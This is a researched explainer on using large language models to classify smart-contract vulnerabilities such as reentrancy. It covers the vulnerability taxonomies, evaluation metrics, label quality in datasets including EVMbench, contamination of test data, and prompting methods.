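# Classifying Smart-Contract Vulnerabilities with Large Language Models, and Explaining the Results to Developers

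## What is a smart-contract vulnerability, and what does it mean to classify one?

A smart contract is a program stored on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain together. It runs when someone sends it a transaction, and it often holds money. Nick Szabo introduced the idea in 1994, but it found its main use two decades later on Ethereum, the best-known blockchain for such programs. Each Ethereum contract has its own address, storage, code and balance in ether, Ethereum's currency (Iuliano, De Vito and Di Nucci, 2026, *When LLM Architectures Meet Smart Contract Vulnerability Detection*). Users pay a fee to run the code, measured in units of "gas". Most developers write Ethereum contracts in Solidity, a language made for the purpose.

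Once a contract is on the blockchain, nobody can edit its code, not even its developers. They can plan around this with a proxy, a contract that holds the funds and forwards every call to a second contract, which an administrator can swap for a newer one. But proxies bring flaws of their own. Without a proxy, a team can only publish a corrected contract and ask users to move their money. Meanwhile, the flawed contract stays in public view. The *Security Considerations* chapter of Solidity's official documentation warns that every execution happens in the open and that the source code is often available too.

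It is therefore best to find flaws before deployment. Teams with enough at stake pay for an audit, in which human specialists review the code for security flaws and write a report. The report consists of findings, each of which names one weakness and usually gives its location and a description. Firms such as Trail of Bits, ConsenSys Diligence and OpenZeppelin publish such reports, from which researchers collect labelled examples. Developers also run static analysers, rule-based tools such as Slither that inspect code without executing it.

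The newer option is a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text and code to continue whatever text it receives. A prompt is the text a user gives the model, here an instruction and a contract's source code. Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on examples of one task, such as contracts paired with the right labels.

### A withdrawal function that pays too early

The function below lets a customer take out everything they have deposited. The term `msg.sender` stands for whoever called the function.

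```solidity
1  function withdraw() external {
2      uint amount = balances[msg.sender];
3      (bool paid, ) = msg.sender.call{value: amount}("");
4      require(paid);
5      balances[msg.sender] = 0;
6  }
```

The function looks up the balance, pays it out, checks that the payment went through and sets the balance to zero. If the recipient is itself a contract, the payment in line 3 also runs the recipient's code, which can call `withdraw()` again. Line 5 has not yet set the balance to zero, so line 2 reads the old balance and line 3 pays a second time. A customer with one ether on deposit can repeat this until the other customers' money is gone. This flaw is called reentrancy because the caller re-enters the function before its first run has finished.

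The standard repair moves line 5 above line 3. A second call then reads a balance of zero and pays nothing. If the payment fails, line 4 cancels the whole transaction, which restores the old balance. The general rule, which Solidity's documentation calls Checks-Effects-Interactions, is to test the conditions first, then update the contract's own records, and only then deal with other contracts. Developers can also add a reentrancy lock, which blocks a second entry while the first is still running.

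In June 2016 an attacker used this flaw to take 3.6 million ether from The DAO, an investment fund that ran as a smart contract. *Where Do Smart Contract Security Analyzers Fall Short?* (Abdelaziz, Alsaghir and Ali, 2026) estimates the loss at about $60 million at the time. Ethereum's community then adopted a hard fork, a controversial change to the blockchain, to recover the money.

Reviewers had repeatedly missed the flaw because, according to DASP's *Reentrancy*, an entry in a 2018 list of common weaknesses, they tended to read functions one at a time and assume that any call to other code would behave as intended. In harder variants, the second call enters a different function from the first, or a different contract that relies on the same records. OWASP's *SC08:2026 Reentrancy Attacks* (2026) traces a $42 million loss in July 2025 at GMX, a trading platform, to an unaudited 2022 patch.

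Whether anyone can lose money depends on more than the order of the lines. If line 3 used `send`, an older way to pay that passes along only 2,300 units of gas, the recipient's code could do very little. Solidity's documentation describes the problem in that case as "not too serious", though still a weakness. Or suppose line 5 subtracted the amount instead of writing zero. Since version 0.8.0, Solidity cancels a transaction when a subtraction would take an unsigned number below zero. The repeated withdrawals would run, but once the balance had been reduced to zero, the next subtraction would fail and undo every payment. OWASP's sample of vulnerable code for 2026 has the reentrancy pattern, but it subtracts in this way and requires compiler version 0.8.20 or later, so the simple repeated withdrawal it is meant to illustrate would fail.

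Practice varies on whether to call such a function vulnerable. Abdelaziz and colleagues first look for the pattern in the code and then search the contract's transaction history for signs of an attack, because a contract can be vulnerable without having been exploited. *Smart Contracts Claimed Vulnerable by the CVE Database* (2026) is a dataset built from a public register of reported software flaws, and its labels record only what somebody claimed, not whether the weakness exists. The EthTrust Community Group, which maintains a security specification for Solidity code, declines to grade severity because a flaw that is critical in one project may be minor in another. Two careful people can therefore understand the same function correctly and still label it differently, which is one source of the faults in labelled data.

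### Five tasks with one name

Researchers use the word "classification" for several different tasks, and a good score on one of them says little about the others.

The simplest task is to decide whether a contract is vulnerable. *Benchmarking LLM-Based Static Analysis for Secure Smart Contract Development* (Susan, Arusoaie and Lucanu, 2026) tests models on pairs of nearly identical contracts, only one of which contains the flaw. The two versions of `withdraw()` would make such a pair. A model that flags both may be responding to the fact that the function sends ether, but it has failed to distinguish the versions by the order of their lines. This kind of mistake is harder to see with unpaired contracts, because an answer of "vulnerable" counts as correct even when it is based on the wrong flaw.

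A stricter task is to choose one class out of several. For `withdraw()`, the correct class is "reentrancy", so "arithmetic error" would be wrong. This works badly when a contract has two flaws, because only one can be reported.

Multi-label classification removes that limit by checking for each class separately. Iuliano and colleagues, who repeat an experiment by Chen and colleagues, have models check each contract for nine classes and reduce the answer to a row of zeros and ones. The original function would get a one for reentrancy and eight zeros. Their test set of 142 contracts therefore requires 1,278 yes-or-no decisions, most of which should be "no".

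In other studies, the model has to identify the faulty lines. The same 142 contracts, a collection called SmartBugs curated, include comments that give the type and line number of each flaw, and the researchers remove these comments before giving the code to a model. Line numbers don't always locate a flaw exactly. The reentrancy flaw in `withdraw()`, for example, lies in the order of lines 3 and 5, so a scorer has to decide beforehand whether naming either one is enough.

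In the last task, the model reads the code and reports whatever is wrong with it, as an auditor would. It has no fixed list of answers to choose from, so someone must judge whether its free-text report describes a known flaw. Susan and colleagues wrote a program to sort model outputs into right and wrong detections, and it agrees with the correct verdict 92% of the time. The program therefore misjudges about one output in twelve, which adds error to any measurement of the model's quality.

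### The lists of classes

To classify vulnerabilities, a model needs a list of classes. Smart-contract research relies heavily on three such lists, and nobody has maintained two of them for years.

The Smart Contract Weakness Classification (SWC) grew out of *EIP-1470*, a 2018 Ethereum Improvement Proposal for a common scheme of names and test cases. The SWC Registry has 37 entries, numbered SWC-100 to SWC-136. The entries are narrow and vary widely in importance, from reentrancy to unused variables and outdated compiler versions. Each entry also points to a class in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a general catalogue of software and hardware weaknesses.

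DASP, the Decentralized Application Security Project, is coarser than SWC. The security consultancy NCC Group (2018) launched it as a ranked top ten and called the ranking a first iteration, but no second one followed. Its tenth class is a catch-all for unknown flaws. *Bridging the Gap* (2025) compares the two lists and points out that SWC has no counterpart to this class.

NCC Group modeled its list on the OWASP foundation's list of web vulnerabilities, which had become a standard reference. OWASP now publishes its own Smart Contract Top 10, which is current. For the latest edition, OWASP (2026) combined data on security incidents in 2025 with a survey of practitioners to forecast the main risks of the coming year. Access control comes first, followed by flaws in business logic and the manipulation of price oracles, the feeds that supply a contract with asset prices.

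The flaw in `withdraw()` appears in all of these lists, under the following names:

| List | Name of the flaw | Maintained? |
|---|---|---|
| SWC Registry | SWC-107, Reentrancy; also "recursive call attack" | Not since 2020 |
| DASP | No. 1, Reentrancy; also "race to empty" and "call to the unknown" | Not since 2018 |
| OWASP Smart Contract Top 10 | SC01 in 2023, SC05 in 2025, SC08 in 2026 | Yes |
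| CWE | CWE-841, Improper Enforcement of Behavioral Workflow | Yes |

A reader who knows the field can match these up, but a scoring program that compares text needs to be given the equivalents. OWASP's numbers are ranks, which change with each edition, so a label such as "SC05" is of little use without a year. "SC05" meant front-running (getting a transaction in ahead of someone else's) in the list of OWASP (2023) and reentrancy in OWASP's *SC05:2025 Reentrancy* (2025). In the 2026 edition, it means missing input validation.

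Classes within a single list also overlap. OWASP's 2026 entry for unchecked external calls covers callbacks that a contract fails to handle safely, and its description adds that these often enable reentrancy. A model that put `withdraw()` in that class would have a decent case, and a test that accepts one answer would still mark it wrong. Another 2026 class, attacks that use flash loans, names a means of attack more than a fault in the code. (A flash loan is a large loan without collateral that the borrower takes out and repays within one transaction.)

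SWC is also old. None of its 37 entries covers price oracles or business logic in general, so a classifier limited to SWC names has no proper label for the second and third risks on OWASP's current list. Researchers still use SWC because so much older data is labeled with its numbers.

SWC has a maintained successor, the EthTrust specification, which eventually took in everything in SWC. Its third version appeared in May 2025, and an open group under the web-standards body W3C has maintained it since April 2026. EthTrust sorts its requirements into three levels by the kind of checking they need. Simple software can reliably test the lowest level, the middle one takes some understanding of Ethereum and Solidity, and the highest takes "a substantial amount of good judgement". These levels matter for what a language model could add, since static analysers already serve the lowest one. They also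 matter for labelling. Abdelaziz and colleagues include contracts that any stranger can destroy, because a simple rule identifies them, but leave out access-control flaws in general, where the right label depends on what the project intended.

Academic authors have proposed further schemes. *Attack-Centric by Design* (2025) groups flaws into eight families by their root cause in the program's structure, and Susan and colleagues use a taxonomy with ten categories. Each may well be more orderly than SWC, but each also adds another set of labels to map to the existing ones. The CVE dataset takes a more practical approach by giving every claim three independently assigned labels, one each from SWC, CWE and a recent academic taxonomy.

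### Counting hits and false alarms

Suppose a model labels each of 100 contracts as vulnerable or not, and 20 of them actually are. It flags 45 as vulnerable, and 18 of those flags are right.

| | Vulnerable | Safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 18 | 27 | 45 |
| Not flagged | 2 | 53 | 55 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

The 18 are true positives, the 27 are false positives, the 2 are false negatives, and the 53 are true negatives. All the usual measures are calculated from these four numbers.

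| Measure | Definition | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Recall (or sensitivity) | Share of vulnerable contracts that the model flags | 18/20 = 0.90 |
| Precision | Share of flags that are right | 18/45 = 0.40 |
| Specificity | Share of safe contracts that the model passes | 53/80 = 0.66 |
| False-positive rate | Share of safe contracts that the model flags | 27/80 = 0.34 |
| F1 | 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) | 0.55 |
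| Balanced accuracy | Average of recall and specificity | 0.78 |
| Youden's J | Recall minus false-positive rate | 0.56 |

The false-positive rate here is 34%, but 60% of the alarms are false. These two measures are easy to confuse, and a developer working through the 45 flags will notice the second. Accuracy, the share of all answers that are right, is also misleading, because a tool that never flagged anything would score 0.80, higher than the model's 0.71.

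Precision also depends on how common flaws are in the test set. With the same recall and false-positive rate, the model's precision rises to 0.73 if half the contracts are vulnerable and drops to about 0.05 if 2% are. The lower figure means roughly nineteen false alarms for every real flaw flagged. F1 falls from 0.80 to 0.10 between the same two cases. Youden's J and balanced accuracy do not change, because they are calculated from separate rates for vulnerable and safe contracts. J is zero for a model that guesses at random and also for one that flags everything, which is why Iuliano and colleagues report it beside F1. J does not measure how many alarms will be false, so a study also needs to report precision and the share of vulnerable contracts in its test set.

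Some of these measures are not always available. A test set of only vulnerable contracts has no safe ones on which to count false alarms. In SmartBugs curated, a contract that counts as negative for reentrancy generally has some other flaw. For open-ended reports, nobody can count the flaws that a report correctly omits, so specificity, the false-positive rate, balanced accuracy and J have no natural meaning, and evaluators have to rely on precision and recall.

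When there are several classes, their scores have to be combined. A macro average is the mean of the class scores, so rare classes count as much as common ones. A micro average pools the counts from all classes before computing the score, so common classes dominate it. Suppose a model finds 81 of 90 reentrancy flaws but only 1 of 10 access-control flaws. Its macro-averaged recall is 0.50 and its micro-averaged recall is 0.82. A weighted average is the mean of the class scores, with each class weighted by its size.

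The choice of how to average recall can hide a failure almost completely. For Dlva, a deep-learning analyser that reads compiled contracts, Abdelaziz and colleagues report a recall of 43.8% on reentrancy and a false-negative rate of 97.9%. By the definitions above, those two figures should add up to 100%. They make sense only if the recall is a weighted average over vulnerable and safe contracts. Dlva caught 2 of the 95 vulnerable contracts, a recall of 2%, and correctly passed 79 of the 90 safe ones, so it was right on 81 of 185 contracts, or 43.8%.

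## Where do the labelled examples come from, and can the labels be trusted?

Researchers need correctly labelled contracts both to train a model and to test it. A model trained on wrong labels learns the labeller's mistakes. If the test labels are wrong, correct answers are counted as errors, and answers that repeat the labeller's mistakes are counted as correct.

### Who labels the contracts

People labelled the older, small datasets by hand. The best known, SmartBugs Curated, has 143 contracts according to two dataset comparisons, though Iuliano and colleagues used 142. It mixes deployed contracts with examples written to show a flaw, several of them from the SWC Registry. Its labels have held up well. Evaluators relabelled the contracts for *An empirical analysis of vulnerability detection tools for solidity smart contracts* (2025) and confirmed the original labels, leaving aside the catch-all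 class "Other". This check favoured the original labels, because a second evaluator reviewed a contract only when the first disagreed with its label. A bigger drawback is that small datasets like this one often lack the scale and complexity of real contracts, as *SoK* (2025), a survey of AI agents for blockchains, points out.

Other hand-made sets are less reliable. *Consolidation of Ground Truth Sets for Weakness Detection in Smart Contracts* (di Angelo and Salzer, 2023) merged thirteen sets whose makers had either checked contracts by hand or planted the flaws themselves. About 2,100 of the judgements covered a contract and weakness that another set had also judged, and 458 of those conflicted. Only 35 turned out to be mistakes. Most of the conflicts arose because teams defined the same class differently, especially reentrancy. The merged set still contained errors, with 11 wrong judgements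 in a random sample of 80.

Hand labelling is slow, so larger sets usually take their labels from static analysers. Alam, Halder and Maiti (2024), in *Detection Made Easy*, built one called VulSmart by running four analysers on each contract and recording a flaw when at least two of them reported it. Two undergraduates annotated the data under a doctoral student's guidance, and three other students validated a tenth of it. The annotators agreed well (a Cohen's kappa of 0.76, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect), but this doesn't show whether the analysers were right.

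Di Angelo and Salzer excluded sets labelled by such votes from their merger. Most analysers look for suspicious patterns, whether or not anyone could exploit them, so a majority can agree on a false alarm. Many also share components or derive from a common ancestor such as Oyente, one of VulSmart's four analysers, so they tend to make the same mistakes.

Audit firms' reports offer professional judgement on a large scale. For *Tailored Prompts, Targeted Protection*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected reports from firms such as CertiK and ConsenSys, extracted the findings from the PDFs with software, and fetched the version of the code that the auditors had examined. But auditors write for a client and report many problems that aren't security flaws. Of the thirteen classes the team chose to study, the largest by far is "centralization", meaning too much power in an administrator's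 hands, with 4,341 cases. Missing event logs account for 1,117 cases and poor error messages for 634, compared with 375 for reentrancy and 24 for flash-loan attacks. The raw findings would therefore give a model far more training examples of untidy code than of flaws that allow theft. Reports also don't usually certify individual functions as safe, so the absence of a finding is weak evidence of safety.

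In public audit contests, independent auditors compete to find flaws in a project within a fixed period. The main organiser is Code4rena, and the Web3Bugs dataset sorts the exploitable bugs from its contests by type. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Logic Meets Magic*, chose the dataset because most of its contracts use Solidity 0.8, which was the prevalent version. Most of EVMbench, a benchmark for agents (language models that work in many steps with tools), also comes from contest findings. OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* (2026) describes the rest as scenarios from the audits of Tempo, a blockchain for payments. Contest labels cover only what the contestants found, so when an agent reports something else, OpenAI cannot reliably tell whether it is a flaw that people missed or a false alarm.

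Labels are cleaner in suites that pair each flawed contract with a safe version, because the pair shows what "safe" means for that flaw. Susan and colleagues modelled their suite on a Toyota benchmark and also use it to test whether descriptive names mislead a model. These suites tend to be small because someone has to produce both versions. For example, one by Dias and colleagues, which di Angelo and Salzer list, has 94 vulnerable contracts, 98 repaired ones and 30 misleading ones. An even split between flawed and safe contracts also makes a given flaw look more common than it is in practice.

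The newest kind of training data includes explanations written by language models. In *Smart-LLaMA*, Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2024) gave two large models labelled contracts and asked them to explain each label and point to the relevant lines. A third model, Llama-3.1-70B, scored the explanations for correctness, completeness and conciseness. Eight doctoral students then reviewed the highest-scoring explanations and corrected them where necessary.

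The weakness is that the writers already know the label, so they have to argue for it even if it is wrong, and the result may read as well as a sound explanation. The scoring model is a poor safeguard. In the paper's detection test, the same Llama model, without special training, called every contract reentrant, though fewer than a third were. The students are therefore the only real check.

| Set | Size | Source of the labels | Code |
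|---|---|---|---|
| SmartBugs Curated | 143 contracts, nine classes | Researchers | Solidity 0.6.4 or older |
| VulSmart | 1,125 samples containing 6,085 contracts, 13 classes | Vote of four analysers | Taken from earlier published sets |
| Zhang and colleagues | 31,165 findings; the paper gives both 2,874 and "over 3,200" projects | Audit firms | Audits up to September 2023 |
| EVMbench | 120 flaws from 40 audits at launch | Mostly contest auditors | Mainly audits from 2024 and 2025 |
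| Paired suite of Susan and colleagues | Pairs in ten categories | The suite's authors | Test cases, some for flaws that no longer occur |
| Smart-LLaMA's training set | 6,249 examples, four classes | Earlier sets and the authors; models wrote the explanations | Many contracts in pre-0.7 syntax |

### How the faults reach the classifier

A model trained on an analyser's output learns to reproduce the analyser's judgements, including its mistakes. *Smart Learning to Find Dumb Contracts* (2023) gives a clear example in Dlva, which was trained on contracts labelled by Slither, using 29 classes for long contracts and 21 for short ones. Unlike Slither, Dlva doesn't need source code, so it can apply what it learned from Slither's labels to contracts whose source hasn't been published. Dlva's average accuracy on small contracts was 97.6%, but this measures its agreement with Slither.

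Abdelaziz and colleagues warn that Dlva inherits Slither's biases. In their benchmark, ScBench, Slither wrongly flagged 16 of the 90 contracts that were safe from reentrancy, and a model that imitated Slither perfectly would flag the same 16. But inherited biases can't explain why Dlva missed nearly all the reentrant contracts, because Slither caught 94 of the 95. Dlva evidently failed to learn what Slither does well, and its high score for agreement with Slither did not show this.

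The firmest figures on wrong labels and their effects come from ordinary software. *Leveraging Self-Paced Learning for Software Vulnerability Detection* (2025) cites an experiment by Nie and colleagues where 30% wrong labels could lower a model's F1 by more than 20%. It also cites Croft and colleagues, who found that only 20% to 71% of the vulnerability labels in real-world datasets were accurate. Wrong labels may have a smaller or larger effect on smart-contract models, but smart-contract datasets certainly contain them. *Robust Smart Contract Vulnerability Detection via Contrastive Learning-Enhanced Granular-ball Training* (2026) attributes this label noise to the many datasets labelled automatically by analysers, scanners or simple rules.

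Duplicates are a separate problem because they can inflate a model's test score. People deploy the same wallet or token contract many times, so a dataset collected by address can contain many copies of one program. Di Angelo and Salzer found that 3,009 of the 10,533 judgements in the Zeus dataset were redundant. They also found 48 contradictions, where the same code had received opposite labels. If one copy is in the training data and another is in the test set, the model can repeat the label it memorised. Suppose that 30 of 100 test contracts also occur in the training data, and that the model gets all of those right but only 60% of the others. It will score 72%, although its accuracy on unfamiliar code is 60%. *R+R* (2025), a study of data quality in security research, describes this leak between training and test sets as a cause of inflated results.

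Removing duplicates is difficult because a copy may differ slightly from the original. Alam and colleagues strip out comments and blank lines and compare a fingerprint of the remaining code, which catches exact copies but misses a copied token contract with a new name. Yu and colleagues first train their model on general Solidity text, whose collectors instead discarded any contract that shared more than 90% of its tokens with another.

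Source code is often missing. When Abdelaziz and colleagues assembled ScBench, they took 756 addresses from one academic dataset but could retrieve verified source code for only 309. A model that reads source code cannot use the other 447. The contracts with source code are not a random sample, because their developers chose to publish it.

ScBench shows how much filtering a usable dataset needs. The team began with 717 contracts from academic datasets and audit reports, all with manually verified labels. They repaired faulty compiler declarations, split up composite files and kept the 653 contracts that ran on all six analysers they planned to compare. They also inspected the code themselves, and for reentrancy they looked for a payment by `call()` before the contract updates its records. By that rule, the variant of `withdraw()` that subtracts the amount would count as vulnerable, even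 on a compiler that blocks the simple repeated withdrawal.

ScBench's main advantage is its 275 safe contracts. SmartBugs Curated has none, and neither does SolidiFI, a set of 350 contracts made by planting seven kinds of bug in existing code. A model trained on such data can label every example correctly by always answering "vulnerable". Even in ScBench, "safe" probably means only that a contract lacks the particular flaw in question, because every contract had to contain at least one of the three flaws under study to be included.

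Most researchers who need safe examples take popular code and assume that it is sound. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Reasoning Approaches for Error Detection in Solidity Smart Contracts* (2026) uses 200 vulnerable contracts and 200 from widely used deployments and reference libraries. Xiao and colleagues use TOP200, roughly 1,000 contracts from 303 well-audited projects. The assumption is reasonable, but when it is wrong, finding a real flaw counts as a false positive. Library code also tends to look more polished than a contract written to demonstrate a bug, so a model could separate the two by style alone.

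The examples are also old. Nothing in the thirteen merged sets is newer than Solidity 0.6.4, and most of the source code dates from 2016 to 2018. The largest class of flaw in the merged sets, with 807 examples, is integer overflow and underflow, in which a result too large or too small for its variable wraps round to a wrong value. Solidity has prevented this by default since version 0.8, released in December 2020. A model that learned from the old examples to flag any unguarded subtraction will therefore raise false alarms on new code.

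Abdelaziz and colleagues deal with this by restricting the arithmetic part of ScBench to contracts for older compilers. That makes the labels right, but a good score there is weak evidence of performance on contracts that people write today. A newer collection instead leaves out a "short addresses" contract from SmartBugs Curated because that flaw is obsolete, according to its *benchmark construction* page.

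Models may also do worse on new code for other reasons. Xiao and colleagues found that recall for some classes fell to 13% on Solidity 0.8, well below the results on version 0.4. They attribute the drop to the models' reliance on familiar libraries. But the newer contracts they tested are also longer and more complicated, so the language version may not be the only cause.

### Four disputed labels in EVMbench

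Recent data can contain the same mistake. On 2 March 2026, twelve days after EVMbench appeared, the security firm OpenZeppelin (2026) published a review of the benchmark's labels. The firm concentrated on audits from after August 2025, which models were least likely to have seen in training. It judged four findings labelled "high severity" to be invalid because the attacks they describe don't work.

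The clearest of the four is about a Tempo contract for ongoing payments. A customer leaves a deposit, and the recipient collects money against signed vouchers, each for the total owed so far. When the arrangement ends, `close()` subtracts what the contract has already paid out from the voucher's total to get the amount still due, and subtracts the voucher's total from the deposit to get the refund. According to the benchmark, an underflow here would let someone drain the deposit.

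Suppose the deposit is 100 and the voucher is for 120. The refund would be −20, but the variable can't hold a negative number. Before version 0.8, Solidity would have wrapped round and produced a refund close to the largest number the variable can hold. This contract requires version 0.8.20 or later, where the compiler checks each subtraction unless the programmer has switched the check off. Taking 120 from 100 therefore cancels the whole transaction, and no money moves. The demonstration that came with the finding was based on the old arithmetic.

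A second label marks reentrancy in a function called `burn()`, but the attack fails for the same reason that repeated withdrawals fail in the subtracting variant of `withdraw()`. Another finding describes someone reusing a signed voucher on a different network, but the signature covers the network's identity. In the last finding, a trader cancels the same order twice to get a double refund, but the first cancellation erases the owner's address, so the second fails a check.

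OpenZeppelin has a stake in this, since it sells audits, is developing its own AI security tools, and concludes that expert review remains essential. Still, the underflow argument holds up, and anyone with the code and the compiler version can check it. OpenZeppelin also presents the errors as a problem with public security data and warns against relying on contest findings alone. This wider conclusion is weaker because all four labels belong to Tempo contracts, so they are little evidence of how often the contest labels are wrong.

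*Introducing EVMbench*, by Paradigm, the investment firm that built the benchmark with OpenAI, mentions an "answer key" that shows each task to be solvable. OpenAI says it made sure the flaws were exploitable in the tasks where agents repair code. It describes no such test for the tasks where agents only report flaws, so a false finding could pass more easily there. Four of the 120 labels are false, so a tool that correctly reports no flaw in those cases can score up to 3.3 percentage points lower on recall than one that repeats the false claims.

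Neither OpenAI nor Paradigm appears to have answered the review publicly. DL News reported 120 flaws at the launch, but OpenAI's page now gives 117 without explaining the difference. The drop of three doesn't match the four invalid labels, and Peng, Wu and Zhou (2026) mention in *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* that two versions of the benchmark's paper differ slightly in their figures, so the new count may come from an unrelated revision rather than a correction. Their tests, which ended on 8 March, still use all 120.

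### When the model has already seen the answers

Even a correct label is less useful for testing a model if it was in the model's training data. Public audits are especially prone to this problem, called contamination, because their reports name the flaw, explain it and often show the fix. A model can then produce the right finding by recalling the report, without analysing the code.

EVMbench runs its tasks without internet access, so an agent can't look up the audit report during the test, but it can still use whatever the model retained from its training text. OpenZeppelin gives May 2025 as the end of the training data for Claude Opus 4.6 and August 2025 for GPT-5.2. Most of the benchmark's audits date from 2024 and 2025, and Peng and colleagues count about 36 of the 40 projects as older than August 2025.

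The benchmark's files also contain a canary string, a marker that lets model developers filter those files out of future training data. Filtering for it doesn't remove the original reports, which are elsewhere on the web without the marker. SmartBugs Curated has a similar problem, since the version with comments identifying each flaw has been public for years.

The surest way to avoid testing models on flaws they saw in training is to use flaws that came to light afterwards. Peng and colleagues collected 22 thefts that took place after mid-February 2026, later than the training data of every model they tested. Each case has one flaw, public or recoverable source code and a confirmed loss, so there is little doubt that the flaw is real. However, the set is small and leaves out both safe contracts and flaws that nobody has exploited.

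The test on new cases also doesn't settle how far contamination inflated the earlier scores. The best agent detected 65% of the flaws in the new cases, against 47.5% in EVMbench, but finding the single flaw behind a theft is a different task from finding everything that a contest turned up. Memorisation therefore remains a plausible influence on the EVMbench scores. Five days after releasing EVMbench, OpenAI announced in *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (2026) that it was dropping that popular programming benchmark because of flawed tests and leakage into training data.

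A clean test set can also become contaminated over time. The 22 thefts are a fair test only for models whose training data ends before February 2026, because newer models may have been trained on published accounts of them.

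## How is a general-purpose model prompted to label a contract?

The easiest way to get a label from a language model is to describe the task, paste in the contract and read the reply. The standard method comes from *When ChatGPT Meets Smart Contract Vulnerability Detection* (Chen, Su and colleagues, 2023), whose experiment Iuliano and colleagues repeated in 2026. Other researchers have since added examples, narrowed the question, or used further model calls to check the first answer.

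### Two prompts for each contract

Chen and colleagues' first prompt opens with a role ("You are a vulnerability detector for a smart contract"). It then lists nine DASP classes with their aliases, followed by an instruction to check for them, the phrase "Think step by step, carefully" and finally the source code. The model replies in free text. For `withdraw()`, a good reply would explain that the payment in line 3 comes before the update in line 5.

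The researchers then paste the reply into a new conversation, so that the earlier exchange can't influence the model. There they ask it to put a 0 or 1 beside each class, as in "Reentrancy: 1". Each contract takes two calls, so one pass over the 142 contracts takes 284.

Chen and colleagues chose the prompt's wording by having GPT-4 rewrite a rough draft and trying the versions on 20 contracts from SmartBugs Curated. They later tested the prompt on the whole collection, including those 20, so its scores may be slightly too high.

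When GPT-3.5 was asked for the zeros and ones directly instead of free text, F1 fell in seven of the nine classes. The paper concludes that a fixed format can harm detection, but the evidence is weaker than that count suggests. Six of the seven drops were under five percentage points, and the one for reentrancy, from 33.8% to 31.5%, was smaller than the usual variation between runs. F1 fell sharply only for unchecked return values, from 59.0% to 37.5%, and it rose for arithmetic errors, from 34.8% to 72.5%. Averaged over all nine classes, F1 was 26.0% with free text and 25.7% with the fixed format.

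The second prompt can also introduce errors. Of 50 converted answers that Chen and colleagues compared with the original replies, 47 were fully consistent, two left out a reported flaw and one added a flaw. This check covers only the conversion. The original replies were often wrong, with an average precision of 22.6% for GPT-4.

Many model services now offer structured output, which largely removes the need for the second call. The developer supplies a schema, such as nine true-or-false fields, and the software blocks any text that doesn't fit it. The answer always has the right form, but its values can still be wrong. A schema that begins with the verdict can also prevent the model from reasoning first, so developers may put a reasoning field before the verdict. Many newer models already reason before writing the formatted answer, so the 2023 result may no longer hold.

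Some researchers still ask for reasoning and structured output in separate steps. In *Knowledge Over Parameters*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) let a model reason freely about a type of flaw and only then ask it to write a detection rule. They cite earlier research for the claim that asking for structured output right away suppresses useful reasoning, but they don't test this themselves.

### Examples, reasoning and the number of classes

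Chen and colleagues' prompt is "zero-shot", meaning it contains instructions and code but no solved examples. A few-shot prompt adds some examples with their labels. Chain-of-thought prompting gets the model to write out its reasoning, either through an instruction such as "think step by step" or through examples that include the reasoning. Few-shot and chain-of-thought prompting can be combined, and both make the prompt or the answer longer and so more expensive. Writing out the reasoning improves the labels in some tests but not in others.

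Researchers also have to decide how many vulnerability classes to ask about at once. *Large Language Model-Powered Smart Contract Vulnerability Detection* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2023) describes the options. A binary prompt covers one class, a multi-class prompt covers several, and an open-ended prompt doesn't list any.

Asking about one class at a time focuses the model on that class, but checking nine classes takes nine calls per contract, and each call is another chance of a false alarm. Closed prompts of either kind miss any flaw that isn't on the list. With an open-ended prompt, GPT-4 found a setup function that anyone could call to take over the token, because the function's name didn't match the contract's. It labelled the flaw "Unexpected Behaviour", but the official label was "Constructor typo".

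### A prompt written for one class

Zhang and colleagues extend the one-class question by writing a separate prompt for each of their 13 classes. Their software first parses the project and extracts code relevant to the function under review, such as the variables it uses, the functions it calls and any modifiers (reusable conditions attached to a function). The prompt combines this code with indicators of the flaw, rules for deciding whether it is present, and examples that security experts have chosen and explained. The model returns a verdict and, if it finds a flaw, the code responsible.

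For `withdraw()`, the software would extract the function, the `balances` record and the outside call in line 3. Under the rule in the reentrancy prompt, a function is vulnerable if it changes the contract's records after an outside call. Line 5 makes such a change, so the model should return `is_vulnerable: true` with the offending lines. Other versions of the function show where the rules help and where they mislead. The table gives the answer for each version if the model follows the rules.

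| Version of `withdraw()` | Answer under the rules | Is it right? |
|---|---|---|
| Balance set to zero after the payment | Vulnerable | Yes |
| Balance set to zero before the payment | Safe | Yes |
| Payment by `send`, balance updated afterwards | Unclear, because one rule calls `send` safe and another flags any later update | Solidity's documentation still calls it a weakness |
| Amount subtracted after the payment, Solidity 0.8 or later | Vulnerable | Doubtful, since the simple repeated withdrawal fails |
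| Original order with a reentrancy lock | Safe | Not always, since the recipient may be able to call an unlocked function that relies on the old balance |

The last row is the most serious because the prompt marks the rule about locks as especially important. A rule that removes many false alarms can also make the model miss a real flaw.

Zhang and colleagues tested the prompts on findings from their collection of audit reports, using GPT-4, which was already an old model when the paper came out in 2026. Average accuracy was 0.91, compared with 0.85 when the examples had no explanations. GPT-4 did worse on reentrancy than on most classes, with a recall of 0.76 and a specificity of 0.85.

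These figures are probably optimistic. The team refined each prompt by studying the cases it got wrong, and the tests for rare classes included some flawed examples that had been used to develop the prompt. The paper describes test sets with at least as many safe examples as flawed ones, but the reentrancy figures are only consistent if about two thirds of the examples were flawed. That high proportion helps explain the reported precision of 0.91. With the same recall and specificity, precision would be 0.36 if one function in ten were flawed.

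The method needs one call per class for each function, and an expert has to prepare every new class. It does not report flaws outside the 13 classes.

### Retrieved examples and external rules

A system can look up the labelled examples that most resemble the code under review, instead of using the same ones every time. As Iuliano and colleagues describe it, Ding and colleagues' SmartGuard (2025) finds the snippets closest to the function in question using CodeBERT, a model that turns code into lists of numbers. It then puts them in the prompt with their labels and the reasoning behind each label.

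A language model writes that reasoning in advance. It labels each snippet, and if the label is wrong, SmartGuard prompts it to reason again. After a set number of failures, SmartGuard gives it the correct label and prompts it for reasoning that leads to that label. Reasoning written to fit a given label has the same weakness as the explanations in Smart-LLaMA's training data.

SmartGuard outperformed Slither and two other conventional tools on SolidiFI, the set of contracts with planted bugs. Planted bugs of one kind probably resemble each other more than natural ones do, which would make a close match easier to find. The lookup takes little compute, but it makes the prompt longer. An unusual flaw may also have no useful match in the library.

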